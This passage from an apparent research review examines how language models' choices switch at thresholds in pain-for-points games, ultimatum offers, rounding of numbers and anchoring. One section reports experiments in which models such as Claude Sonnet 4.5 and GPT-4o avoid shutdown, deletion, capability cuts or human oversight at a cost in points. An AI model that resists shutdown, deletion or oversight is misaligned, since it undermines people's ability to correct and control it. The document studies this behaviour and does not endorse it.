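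The words "extremely" and "very" may have had a similar effect at the mild end. Command R+ chose "extremely mild" pleasure in eight runs, "very mild" pleasure in four and "mild" pleasure in none, as if the added words meant stronger pleasure. GPT-4o accepted pains of 1 and 2 out of 10 almost every time but avoided "extremely mild" pain in 90% of runs. This would fit a fixed exchange rate between pain and points only if GPT-4o treated "extremely mild" pain as worse than 2 out of 10.

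Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two thresholds are easier to reconcile. Under one common medical convention, pain ratings of 1 to 3 are mild and 4 to 6 are moderate. The model accepted "mild" pain and mostly avoided "moderate" pain, and on the numerical scale it switched between 2 and 3, close to the convention's boundary between 3 and 4. Its threshold may therefore depend on the severity of the pain rather than on how the prompt expresses it. But the model could also have learned from medical texts that moderate pain calls for action, in which case it would be reproducing a learned threshold rather than weighing pain against points.

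### The stakes never change

Keeling and colleagues based the game on experiments with animals. In one of these, Elwood and Appel gave hermit crabs electric shocks of different voltages and recorded when the crabs left their shells. Crabs left high-quality shells at 17.7 volts on average and low-quality ones at 15 volts. This difference suggests that the crabs weighed the shock against the value of the shell.

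The points game has no equivalent of the second shell, because avoiding pain or gaining pleasure always means giving up exactly one point. GPT-4o switches at a pleasure of 5, perhaps because the pleasure becomes worth more than a point there, or perhaps because the model treats the middle of the scale as the line between a little pleasure and a lot. Jonathan Birch, who worked on the study, says in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* that scientists can't yet know why the models behave as they do.

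Changing the range of the scale would only partly show why a model switches. If the scale ran from 0 to 20, with the same descriptions at both ends, a model that reacts to the numeral 5 should still switch at 5, and a model that reacts to the midpoint should switch at 10. But a model that weighs the pleasure against the point should also switch at about 10, since 10 out of 20 describes roughly the same intensity as 5 out of 10. An experimenter would have to change the points to tell these last two apart. If choosing 3 earned ten points more than choosing 2, a model that makes a trade-off should switch at a higher intensity or not at all, while a model that reacts to the midpoint should still switch at the midpoint.

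### Threats of shutdown and deletion

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game, with one point at stake, but replaced pain with consequences for the AI system itself. In five versions, choosing 3 led to a cut in computing power, restricted capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 led to free time. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 50 runs at each level. The levels started at 0, where the prompt mentions the consequence but rules it out, which shows whether a model reacts to the mere mention of a threat.

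Eight models and six consequences make 48 combinations. According to the abstract of the November 2025 version, 23 had a statistically significant relation between intensity and choice, 15 had a switch point within the scale, and 5 had a coherent pattern. The introduction instead gives the coherent share as 8.3%, which would be four combinations, and the results table contains 16 significant switch points within the scale rather than 15.

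A change counted as coherent only if it was significant and fairly large, and the choices never reversed direction from one level to the next. This last condition is very strict when each percentage comes from 50 random runs, because one stray answer can break it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always choosing 3 to never choosing 3 as capability restrictions increased, but Mikaelson and colleagues still classed the pattern as unstable. More than five combinations therefore probably had an orderly response. But a model that switches at 5 only because 5 is the midpoint would also pass as coherent.

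There is no sign that the midpoint of the scale generally attracts switches. The 16 switch points in the results table range from 0.49 to 8.45, and four lie between 4 and 6, where an even spread over the scale would put about three.

The switch point also varied within the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at 1.42 for cuts in computing power, 2.99 for shutdown, 3.83 for oversight and 4.50 for deletion. A familiar point on the 0-to-10 scale can't explain these differences, though it might still explain an individual switch point.

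The model also switched at 4.58 for capability restrictions, but that result is hard to interpret because the prompt apparently mislabeled the scale, describing its ends as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the same prompt was the only one that Mikaelson and colleagues classed as a smooth adjustment to intensity.

### Deletion at even odds

In the deletion prompt, the levels stood for probabilities, with 10 meaning certain deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 chose 3 in every run at level 0 and in none from level 1 upwards. The mere mention of deletion cannot explain this change, because the level 0 prompt mentioned it too. The model may have treated any risk above zero as unacceptable, or it may have given deletion so much weight that a 10% chance outweighed one point. Testing smaller probabilities, such as 1% or 0.01%, would help distinguish these explanations.

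Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 3 in every run up to level 4 and in none from level 5 upwards. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as a weighing of risk in which the model avoids deletion once its probability reaches 50%. Even odds are a salient threshold, however, and a short calculation suggests that the model was not simply balancing points against risk. Suppose that deletion is as bad as losing D points and has probability p. Choosing 3 is then better than choosing 2 as long as

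3 − pD > 2, or p < 1/D

A switch between 40% and 50% implies that D is between 2 and 2.5. The model would then be treating the deletion of its weights, the learned numbers that define it, as less serious than losing the three points from a single choice. It seems more likely that the model is using a rule of thumb about even odds.

But that rule didn't hold when Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the test with 10 runs per level and added the sentence "This is the FINAL round of the game" to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched between levels 3 and 4, which even odds can't explain. A player who expected to lose the three points along with the weights would switch there, since 3(1 − p) is greater than 2 only when p is below one third. There is no direct evidence that the model made this calculation, and it would be odd for it to do so only in the final round.

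The extra sentence tested whether models avoid these threats to keep scoring in later rounds. If so, their aversion should weaken when there are no later rounds. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more averse to deletion, and GPT-4o's switch point for human oversight fell from 7.34 to 3.82. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points moved much less. The numbers on the scale and the points at stake were the same in both versions, so for some models the surrounding text can matter more than any particular number on the scale.

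### Two price levels

An experiment with only two price levels can show that a model responds to price, but not the price at which its behaviour changes. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room had letters on topics the model had earlier said it would like to discuss. In one condition, all the rooms were free. In another, after the model had read four letters, entry to its favourite room cost 20 coins, while the other rooms cost 10, 10 and 2. The model had 200 coins to spend.

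Claude Opus 4 still read the most letters in its favourite room, an average of 6.0 per session, against 4.0 in the cheapest room. Claude Sonnet 4 read about 55% of its letters in its favourite room when entry was free and about 28% when it cost 20 coins. The charge probably contributed to this drop, but the model also got stuck in repetitive loops, which may have affected the result.

For the favourite room, this gives a choice curve with only two points, at 0 and 20 coins. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the room could have dropped at the first coin, at 10 coins or gradually. Tagliabue and Dung also note that they never told the models what the coins were worth, so it is unclear what a threshold in coins would mean. An experimenter looking for a threshold would have to give the coins a stated use and raise the price of the favourite room one coin at a time while keeping the other prices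 fixed.

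## Ultimatum offers and the human habit of refusing less than a third

The ultimatum game can test whether a model's threshold moves when the stakes change, which the game with stated pains can't do because it always puts one point at stake. Under the usual rules, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any offer above zero. But people often refuse offers of less than about a third of the total, and this result is famous enough that a model could have learned it from its training text.

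### Why people refuse low offers

People may refuse low offers out of anger or because they want to change the outcome. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared these motives in games where proposers chose between an even split and an 80:20 split in their own favour. Responders refused the unequal offer 33.3% of the time when refusal left the proposer with nothing, and 6.5% of the time when the proposer kept the 80% regardless, although they reported more anger in the second case. They seem to have refused mainly to punish the proposer or even out the result.

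A formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt describes such motives. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the outcome is worth

x − α(y − x) to a player who has less, and x − β(x − y) to a player who has more.

Here α measures how much the player minds being behind and β how much the player minds being ahead. When the players divide a total T and a refusal pays nothing, the break-even offer is

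x / T = α / (1 + 2α).

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as typical human values of α, which measures dislike of unequal outcomes. These values put the break-even offer between 27% and 33% of the total, so this dislike can produce a threshold near a third without any effect from round numbers.

The human threshold varies. *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making* describes refusals as especially common below 20% of the total, while *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* puts the limit at 40%. Refusals also varied with the stakes in *Money talks*, where people refused unfair offers 56% of the time when the sums were small and 38% when they were large.

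### Nine offers under two sets of rules

Bin Tareaf wanted to know whether models remember the human threshold or work out their own. In the altered game, where a responder who refuses gets 40 points, these two explanations predict different choices only for offers between 30 and 40. At first each model played both roles, and seven of the nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games for each offer under each set of rules.

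R1-Distill's answers in the altered game matched the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% for all twelve models. Even a model that refused every offer would have scored at least 67%, because six of the nine offers were below 40. The table shows the thresholds of five other models. A threshold seems to be the highest offer a model refuses, judging by Bin Tareaf's description of Qwen3-32B.

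| Model | Threshold under the usual rules | Threshold when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |

Paying for refusals should make a model refuse more, so the last two models moved the wrong way. Bin Tareaf describes Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B as moving in the right direction without reaching the required threshold. This seems too harsh for Qwen2.5-7B, because an offer of 40 is worth as much as a refusal, so a model that refuses 40 and accepts 45 loses nothing. Qwen2.5-7B may have refused some lower offers inconsistently, but its threshold is compatible with the payoffs.

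Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Bin Tareaf counts 540 such games, but nine offers, played twenty times each under two sets of rules, make only 360. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 8B refused too rarely and irregularly to have a threshold in the altered game. The threshold didn't move in the remaining three models, which by elimination are Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B refused nearly every offer under the usual rules.

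As early as 2022, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* reported that the smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate.

### Is Qwen3-32B remembering a threshold?

Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because it switched near the human threshold and not at 40. The model also followed a familiar human pattern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where people often stop cooperating in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds.

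Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, similarly concludes that the older Qwen2.5 models retrieve a response that suits the type of game and don't work one out from their position in it. The models played a game of repeated contributions to a common pool. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but it didn't contribute less in a round that the prompt identified as the last, except at one temperature setting.

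Memory doesn't explain Qwen3-32B's ultimatum choices so easily, though. The human threshold of about a third comes from the standard game, so a model that remembered it from training text should show it most clearly there, but Qwen3-32B had no threshold in that game. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each game, and their answers didn't predict how they played.

People also don't keep to a third when they are paid for refusing. In *Outside Options and Social Comparison in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Knez and Camerer (1995) had people divide $10, with the responder getting $2 or $4 after a refusal. Responders refused about half of the offers, more than in similar experiments without such payments. In *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2017) found that responders gradually demanded more as their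 payment for refusing rose. For Bin Tareaf's altered game, the Fehr-Schmidt formula with typical human values gives a threshold between 40 and 44 points if the proposer gets nothing after a refusal. Qwen3-32B may have reproduced a well-known number from human experiments, but it didn't choose as people would in this game.

### A threshold that takes the proposer into account

The same formula offers another explanation for Qwen3-32B. Suppose that a responder doesn't mind having less than the proposer (α = 0) but does mind having more. Under the usual rules, this responder accepts every positive offer and has no threshold. In the altered game, a refusal gives the responder 40 points and the proposer none, which is worth 40 − 40β. The responder should therefore accept any offer above

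40(1 − β).

If β is between about 0.18 and 0.25, the predicted switch falls between 30 and 33, where Qwen3-32B switched. Corazzini and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.3 as the typical human range for β. A general bias towards accepting, worth 7 to 10 points, would have the same effect. Either way, the model's threshold would have moved because the payment for refusing changed.

Some evidence suggests that models can be generous in this way. Corazzini and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-7B with totals from 2 to 10 and estimated its β at 0.542, well above the human range. The model accepted almost any positive offer, so it showed no sign of a one-third threshold. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 0.454 for α, which implies that the model would refuse anything below 24% of the total.

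As a proposer, Qwen3-32B offered an average of 49 points out of 100, which could reflect generosity or caution about being refused. But in a game where players contribute to a common pool, it gave nothing by the last round. The formula fits its ultimatum choices, but this is weak evidence of a stable concern about the other player.

### Two offers that aren't round

The number 30 is both round and close to the human threshold. LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory, published research code in 2025 that also documents thresholds at round percentages in other models: 20% for GPT-4.5, 30% for Llama 3.3 and 50% for several more.

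The schedule of offers makes roundness especially hard to rule out as a cause, because the only two offers that don't end in zero or five, 33 and 37, are also the two that Qwen3-32B accepted against its interest. The model might treat such precise offers as more carefully considered, or process them differently. An offer of 35 would help distinguish roundness from a threshold. The model should accept 35 if it has a threshold just above 30, and refuse it if it accepted 33 and 37 because they aren't round.

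A model that refuses "less than 30%" should accept 30, and one that refuses "less than a third" should refuse 33, which is slightly less than a third of 100. Qwen3-32B refused 30 and accepted 33, so if it was using a remembered rule, the rule would have to be approximate. Testing offers of 31 and 32 would help to identify such a rule.

The evidence for Qwen3-32B's misplaced threshold is also limited. It comes from two offers and forty games, and the errors lost few points. Over one pass through the nine offers, a perfect player earns 375 points and Qwen3-32B's pattern earns 365.

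R1-Distill may have succeeded because it reasons before it answers. The Qwen3 models have an optional reasoning mode, but Bin Tareaf switched it off so that R1-Distill would be the only reasoning model in the comparison. Reasoning can change these models' choices: in the prisoner's dilemma, asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points. Running the offer schedule with reasoning switched on would show whether Qwen3-32B still accepts 33 and 37. There is some reason to expect a change, because reasoning weakened the refusals at powers of ten in the earlier waiting-room experiment.

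### Totals of 70 and 130 points

The 700-point game described earlier multiplies every amount by seven, so it would not show whether a model's threshold comes from a remembered figure of one third or from concern for the proposer. Both thresholds would grow by the same factor. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change the total and the payment for refusing separately.

The next table shows where a model should switch from refusing to accepting under each of five explanations. The explanation based on concern for the proposer assumes β = 0.2.

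| Explanation | Total 100, refusing pays 40 | Total 70, refusing pays 28 | Total 130, refusing pays 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares only its own points | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Remembers a third of the total | 33 | 23 | 43 |
| Takes the proposer's loss into account | 32 | 22 | 22 |
| Reacts to the number 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Uses the multiple of ten nearest to a third | 30 | 20 | 40 |

The last two columns differ only in the total. A model's switch point should stay the same if its choice depends on how the offer compares with the payment for refusing, but should move by about 20 points if the choice is based on a learned share of the total. The offers need to be one point apart to distinguish a threshold of exactly a third from one at the nearest multiple of ten, because the two predictions differ by only about three points.

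Changing the total might affect the model's choices for other reasons. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a cooperation game by the same factor. The models' behaviour changed, although in theory it should not have, and the size of the effect depended strongly on the language of the prompt. Using totals both below and above 100 helps, because a general reaction to larger numbers should move the threshold in opposite directions at 70 and 130. Running the standard game at each total would give another comparison.

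*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of emotions, already varies both the offer and the total in the standard game, with several wordings of each prompt. Most of its models refused more often after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust, and the paper suggests they may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the game in their training data. Acceptance rates for each combination of offer and total could also show whether a model switches from refusing to accepting at a fixed share of the total or at a fixed number of points.

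### A switch point explained as typical of people

Asking a model why it switched seems easier than running more games. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked this about choices between money in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in question 1 to 13 cents in question 8, and each model gave the number of the first question where it would choose to wait.

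DeepSeek's model answered 7, the question where the earlier payment is 14 cents. When asked how it knew, it replied that its answer was based on "a model of common human decision-making" and that an increase of about 30% was a common threshold for waiting. That rule doesn't produce its answer, because going from 14 to 20 cents is an increase of 43%. Someone who waits for an extra 30% would already switch at question 6, where the earlier payment is 15 cents.

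When the researchers repeated the question, the model answered 5, and it then described both answers as typical of people. Alibaba's Qwen3 changed its answer from 5 to 4 and gave much the same explanation. We can't learn why a model chose one switch point from an explanation that fits several. Both models also gave their explanations only after answering, as in the case of free money.

How a model responds to instructions is better evidence that it is imitating someone. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini became more willing to wait when told to be future-oriented and less willing when told to be present-oriented. They also favoured waiting when told to answer as an AI. Their switch points depend on the character they are asked to play, so their switch points without instructions may also reflect an assumed character.

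The models answered by choosing a number from 1 to 8, so they may also have picked a plausible place in the list without weighing the money. Adding questions that continue down to 7 cents would test this. The longer list should lower the amount at which a model switches if it favours a place towards the end, but not if it compares the payments.

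## Peaks at multiples of ten, in choices and in the numbers models produce

Some experiments show a model an amount and ask for a yes or no, while others ask the model to write the amount itself. Round numbers can matter in both. When a model refuses exactly €10 in a yes-or-no experiment, it must be reacting to something in the prompt, because its reply contains no number. When the model writes the amount, a habit of writing or avoiding round numbers also matters.

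### Loss rates from 0 to 100%

Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) tested in *CBEVAL* whether round numbers in a prompt affect a model's choices. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, that one of two stocks "makes a loss i% of the time", with i ranging from 0 to 100, and asked which stock it would invest in. The prompt gave no information about the other stock. The probability that the model named stock A had prominent peaks where i was a multiple of ten.

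Each peak is an upward notch. Every loss rate in the prompt has the same form, so no extra phrase such as "and 0 cents" appears or disappears at the round numbers. Roundness is therefore a more likely cause here than in the waiting-room experiment.

It is unclear, however, which stock made the losses in GPT-4o-mini's prompt, and so whether round loss rates drew the model towards the loss-making stock (if it was A) or away from it (if it was B). Shaikh and colleagues had two versions of the prompt, one in which stock A makes the losses and one in which stock B does. Their text assigns the first version to GPT-4o-mini and describes the peaks as interrupting an expected decline, which makes sense only if A makes the losses. But the graph's caption names the version with B. The text also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred B at loss rates of up to 20%, and takes this as a sign that the model understood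 that a low loss rate is good, which makes sense only if B makes the losses.

The evidence is also limited, because the graph shows only one model and one prompt, and Shaikh and colleagues don't report the peaks' heights. They add that other prompts changed the curve but kept the peaks, which they now place at multiples of five. Changing the wording had a more obvious effect. GPT-4o strongly preferred a stock described as making a profit 70% of the time, but turned against it when the prompt said it made a loss 30% of the time.

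### Grades, portfolios and confidence

The evidence that models write round numbers is much stronger. Shaikh and colleagues also had a model grade 1,000 student essays on a scale from 1 to 100. The grades clustered at multiples of five, and 65 was the most common.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) measured rounding in models' investment advice. They invented 1,000 clients and asked GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 to divide each client's money among up to 20 products, using percentages that add up to 100. Although the prompt didn't ask for rounding, between 89% and 100% of each model's percentages were multiples of five, with GPT-4o at 100%.

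About a fifth of whole numbers are multiples of five, so Ross and Lo subtract that share in a bias index:

b = (p − 0.20) / 0.80

Here p is the observed share of multiples of five. An index of 0 means no excess rounding, and an index of 1 means every answer is a multiple of five. With p = 0.63, the index is 0.43/0.80, or about 0.54. A model would get the same index if it chose only among multiples of five 54% of the time and picked evenly among all whole numbers the rest of the time.

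The answers within a portfolio aren't independent, because the percentages add up to 100. A portfolio of whole-number percentages can't have exactly one that isn't a multiple of five. Moving one percentage point from one fund to another turns two round allocations into two that aren't round, so the index can change faster than the number of separate decisions.

The figure of 63% comes from a second condition, in which the models had to search the web for interest rates and market news before giving advice. The share of multiples of five fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o. Spreading the money more thinly after searching would call for smaller and less round percentages, but it doesn't seem to explain the drop. The largest GPT-5.4 model rounded far less even though the concentration of its portfolios fell by only 0.01 on Ross and Lo's scale, while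 GPT-4o's fell by 0.06 and its rounding barely changed.

Another possibility is that exact figures in the search results encourage exact figures in the answer. Two other language models judged whether each model's written justifications were better grounded in market conditions with or without search. They chose the search-based justifications in every case for the largest GPT-5.4 model, but in only 10% of cases for GPT-4o. The smallest GPT-5.4 model fits this explanation less well, because its rounding fell about as much as the largest model's even though the judges chose its search-based justifications in only 45% of cases.

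The scale in a prompt also affects rounding. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer test questions and state their confidence in each answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, between 89% and 97% of the stated values were multiples of five. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, but only 85% of those answers were correct.

On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, the share of multiples of five fell to between 58% and 68%. Multiples of five make up 7 of the 36 whole numbers on this scale, or 19%, compared with 21% on the full scale, so their availability doesn't explain the drop. Part of it may come from models ignoring the scale, since 9% to 21% of the replies were clearly outside it and Dai and Wang count only round values within the range. Even so, most answers were still multiples of five, although the ends of the scale gave no reason to use them.

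### Random numbers that avoid tens

The preference for round numbers reverses when models are asked to pick a random number. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) prompted open-weight models with "Give me a random integer between 1 and [N], inclusive", with N from 5 to 100. The study compares base models, trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to act as assistants.

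Ansari computed the probability of each number from the model's scores instead of counting sampled answers. This is the product of the probabilities of the number's tokens, multiplied by the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, the figure for 1 would include every answer that starts with a separate token for 1, such as 17 in some models.

The table gives the typical probability of round numbers as a multiple of their probability under an even spread. It leaves out 1 and N, which the models avoid for other reasons.

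| Numbers and type of model | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10, base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Multiples of 10, tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5, base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Other multiples of 5, tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Base models pick multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict, while tuned models hardly ever pick them. The last column is the most reliable, because the range from 1 to 20 contains only one multiple of ten once 20 is left out. Tuned models also avoid the rounder numbers more strongly. Their most common favourite between 1 and 100 was 42.

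None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, but an earlier study suggests that the pattern isn't limited to small open models. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) collected 75,600 answers from six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0. According to Ansari, the most common answers between 1 and 100 in that study were 37, 47 and 73.

### What the number is for

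Models probably favor round numbers for grades, portfolio shares and confidence levels because these are estimates. A grade of 65 rather than 67, for example, avoids precision that the grader can't justify. Models probably avoid round numbers when asked for a random one because a random number is supposed to look as if nobody had a reason for choosing it, and 50 looks more deliberate than 47.

The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes out before answering gives some support to this explanation. Coronado-Blázquez found that in about 10% of its attempts, the model proposed something "central", usually 50 or 67 on the scale to 100, and immediately dropped it. It often ended with a well-known choice such as 42 or 73. Written reasoning doesn't prove what determined the answer, however.

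Kubovy and Psotka, whom Ansari cites, explained people's choices in a similar way. They argued that people asked for the first number that comes to mind often say 7 because they look for a number that seems spontaneous. In their theory, people rule out the ends of the range, the middle and even numbers, but Kubovy and Psotka didn't mention round numbers. Tuned models may have learned human habits from the examples used in their further training, but Ansari couldn't test this because the developers haven't published those examples.

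*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), a study of models that grade texts, asked five models for random numbers within a range of scores, with and without a description of the grading task. Adding the description significantly changed which numbers the models favoured. Without it, Llama favoured the highest scores and Gemma the lowest and highest, whereas Ansari's tuned models almost never picked either end of a range.

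A better test would keep the model and the range fixed and change only what the number is for. The same model could give a number from 1 to 100 as a random pick, as a grade and as a price in euros. If the purpose determines how often the model gives multiples of ten, they should be rare among the random picks and common among the grades and prices.

A preference for writing round numbers could also affect yes-or-no choices when a model reasons first. A model might write that an hour of the user's time is worth about €10 and then compare each offer with that figure. Its answer would switch at €10 because it had rounded its estimate, even though it compared each offer with that estimate sensibly.

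### Digit frequencies and single neurons

One possible source of such preferences is how often numbers occur in training text. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, studied this for single digits. In many collections of real-world numbers, the first digit is d with a probability of about

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. This regularity is known as Benford's law. Shao and colleagues found a similar bias towards small digits in a 22-terabyte collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and when an answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

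Shao and colleagues traced the bias to neurons, small computing units inside the network, that raise the score of a particular digit. The strength of these neurons' preference for each digit had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit's frequency in the text. However, that figure rests on only a handful of digits, and any two quantities that both fall steadily from 1 to 9 would correlate strongly. They got better evidence about the neurons by switching off the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1, which cut that digit's share in Mistral 7B's answers to root problems from 21.6% to 10.7%.

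Shao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the training text causes the bias. Showing that would require training models on altered text. Their result also concerns small digits, not round numbers. Dai and Wang suggest that the frequency of numbers in training text explains the round confidence values too. Ansari's base models are evidence against a simple version of this idea, because they learned from text in which round numbers are common but didn't favour multiples of ten when asked for a random number. Frequency might still lead models to default to round numbers when they estimate.

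In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) edited neurons in three related Qwen3 models to change which numbers they chose. When Qwen3-4B was asked for a number between 1 and 40, setting a single neuron to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%. Huang and Liu had picked this neuron for its effect in the same range, but they measured these shares on new wordings of the request. Zeroing any one of 100 random neurons raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.3 percentage points.

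A second experiment shows how a gradual change inside a model can produce a sudden change in its answer. Given one prompt asking for a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 59.6% and 15 a probability of 40.4%. Huang and Liu raised the activity of the same neuron in small steps just before the model began its answer. The probabilities shifted smoothly to 49.2% for 17 and 50.7% for 15, and the model's top answer changed from 17 to 15 between two neighbouring steps.

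The flip depended on the near tie. Of the eighteen prompts Huang and Liu examined, this was the only one in which an edit changed the most likely number. In a typical prompt, one of the two numbers was about 400 million times as likely as the other, and the edit changed that ratio by only about a quarter. As on a steep choice curve, the sudden switch didn't require an abrupt change inside the model. Huang and Liu did not establish why the model originally preferred 17, and they did not study round numbers.

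### Thresholds that come from rounding

Rounded answers can create a threshold where the underlying values have none. Suppose a researcher asks a model, on behalf of many users, for the lowest payment that would make a delay acceptable. The amounts the model would accept are spread evenly between €40 and €60, but it always states the nearest multiple of five. The researcher then uses these answers to work out how many users would accept each offer.

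| Offer | €44 | €45 | €49 | €50 | €54 | €55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, from the underlying minimums | 20% | 25% | 45% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Accept, from the stated minimums | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

Between €49 and €50, the underlying rate rises by 5 percentage points but the calculated rate rises by 25, because everyone with a minimum from €47.50 up to €52.50 has been moved to €50. The calculated curve is flat from €45 to €49 and jumps again at €55, so someone who looked only at offers around €50 could easily conclude that €50 has a special meaning for the model.

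Rounding also creates jumps when the researcher varies something other than money. If a model values waiting time at 80 cents a minute and rounds to the nearest €5, its answer will be €50 for any wait from 60 to 65 minutes and €55 for 66 minutes. The extra minute seems to add €5, although the model values it at only 80 cents. The portfolios in Ross and Lo's study could mislead in the same way, because a model that gradually reduces the share of stocks as clients get older would appear to do so in steps of five percentage points.

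In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much shoppers in the Philippines would pay for premium cocoa products, and used the answers to choose a selling price. The amounts tended to end in 0 or 5, so the calculated demand dropped sharply just above those prices. Real people's bids in an auction showed the same pattern.

These thresholds matter when setting a price. A seller who charges 51 pesos loses every customer whose bid was 50, whatever the reason for that bid. Baek and colleagues found that the models' main advantage over random guesses came from producing amounts that end in 0 or 5. The models' answers were only slightly closer to the bids of the people they imitated than to those of people matched at random, with average errors of 22.4 and 23.1 pesos. The round amounts therefore helped predict at which prices demand would drop, but were little help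 in predicting how much any one person valued the product.

To find out what a model itself would accept, a researcher can test its stated price with direct offers. If the model gives €50 as its minimum but accepts €47, the threshold at €50 came from rounding.

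## Unrelated numbers in the prompt that move a model's answer

Direct offers can also give a misleading price if an unrelated number in the prompt affects the answer. Suppose a model's switch point for an inconvenience is €8 when the prompt mentions €5, but €14 when it mentions €25. The model then tends to accept offers from €9 to €13 when the prompt mentions €5 and refuse the same offers when it mentions €25, although the inconvenience hasn't changed.

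The table shows the acceptance rates for the choice curve used earlier, with b = 8 and T = 1.

| Offer | €6 | €8 | €10 | €12 | €14 | €20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions €5 | 9% | 50% | 86% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Prompt mentions €25 | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 23% | 50% | 95% |

An experimenter who tested only €10 would conclude that the unrelated number had reversed the model's preference, while one who tested only €20 would see almost no effect. The shift in the switch point is a better measure because it doesn't depend on which offer the experimenter picks.

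The anchoring index is the shift divided by the distance between the anchors. Here it is (14 − 8) / (25 − 5) = 0.3, slightly below the 0.36 for people's estimates in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Most anchoring experiments on language models also ask for an estimate rather than a yes or no, so it is less clear how strongly anchors move a model's switch point.

### Higher-or-lower questions and passing mentions

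Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, planted numbers in two ways. In 60 questions, the model first had to answer whether the true number was higher or lower than a given figure, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then give its own estimate. Another 40 questions only mentioned an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate. In one, a slot machine stopped on 114, and the model then had to estimate a pelican's weight in kilograms.

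The researchers asked most questions 100 times under each condition. They counted a higher-or-lower question as anchored if the index, calculated from median answers, was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For numbers mentioned in passing, they compared answers with and without the number and required a statistically significant average difference of more than 20%. The table covers eight of their eleven models, all from 2024 and 2025.

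| Model | Average index, higher-or-lower questions | Higher-or-lower questions anchored | Passing mentions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

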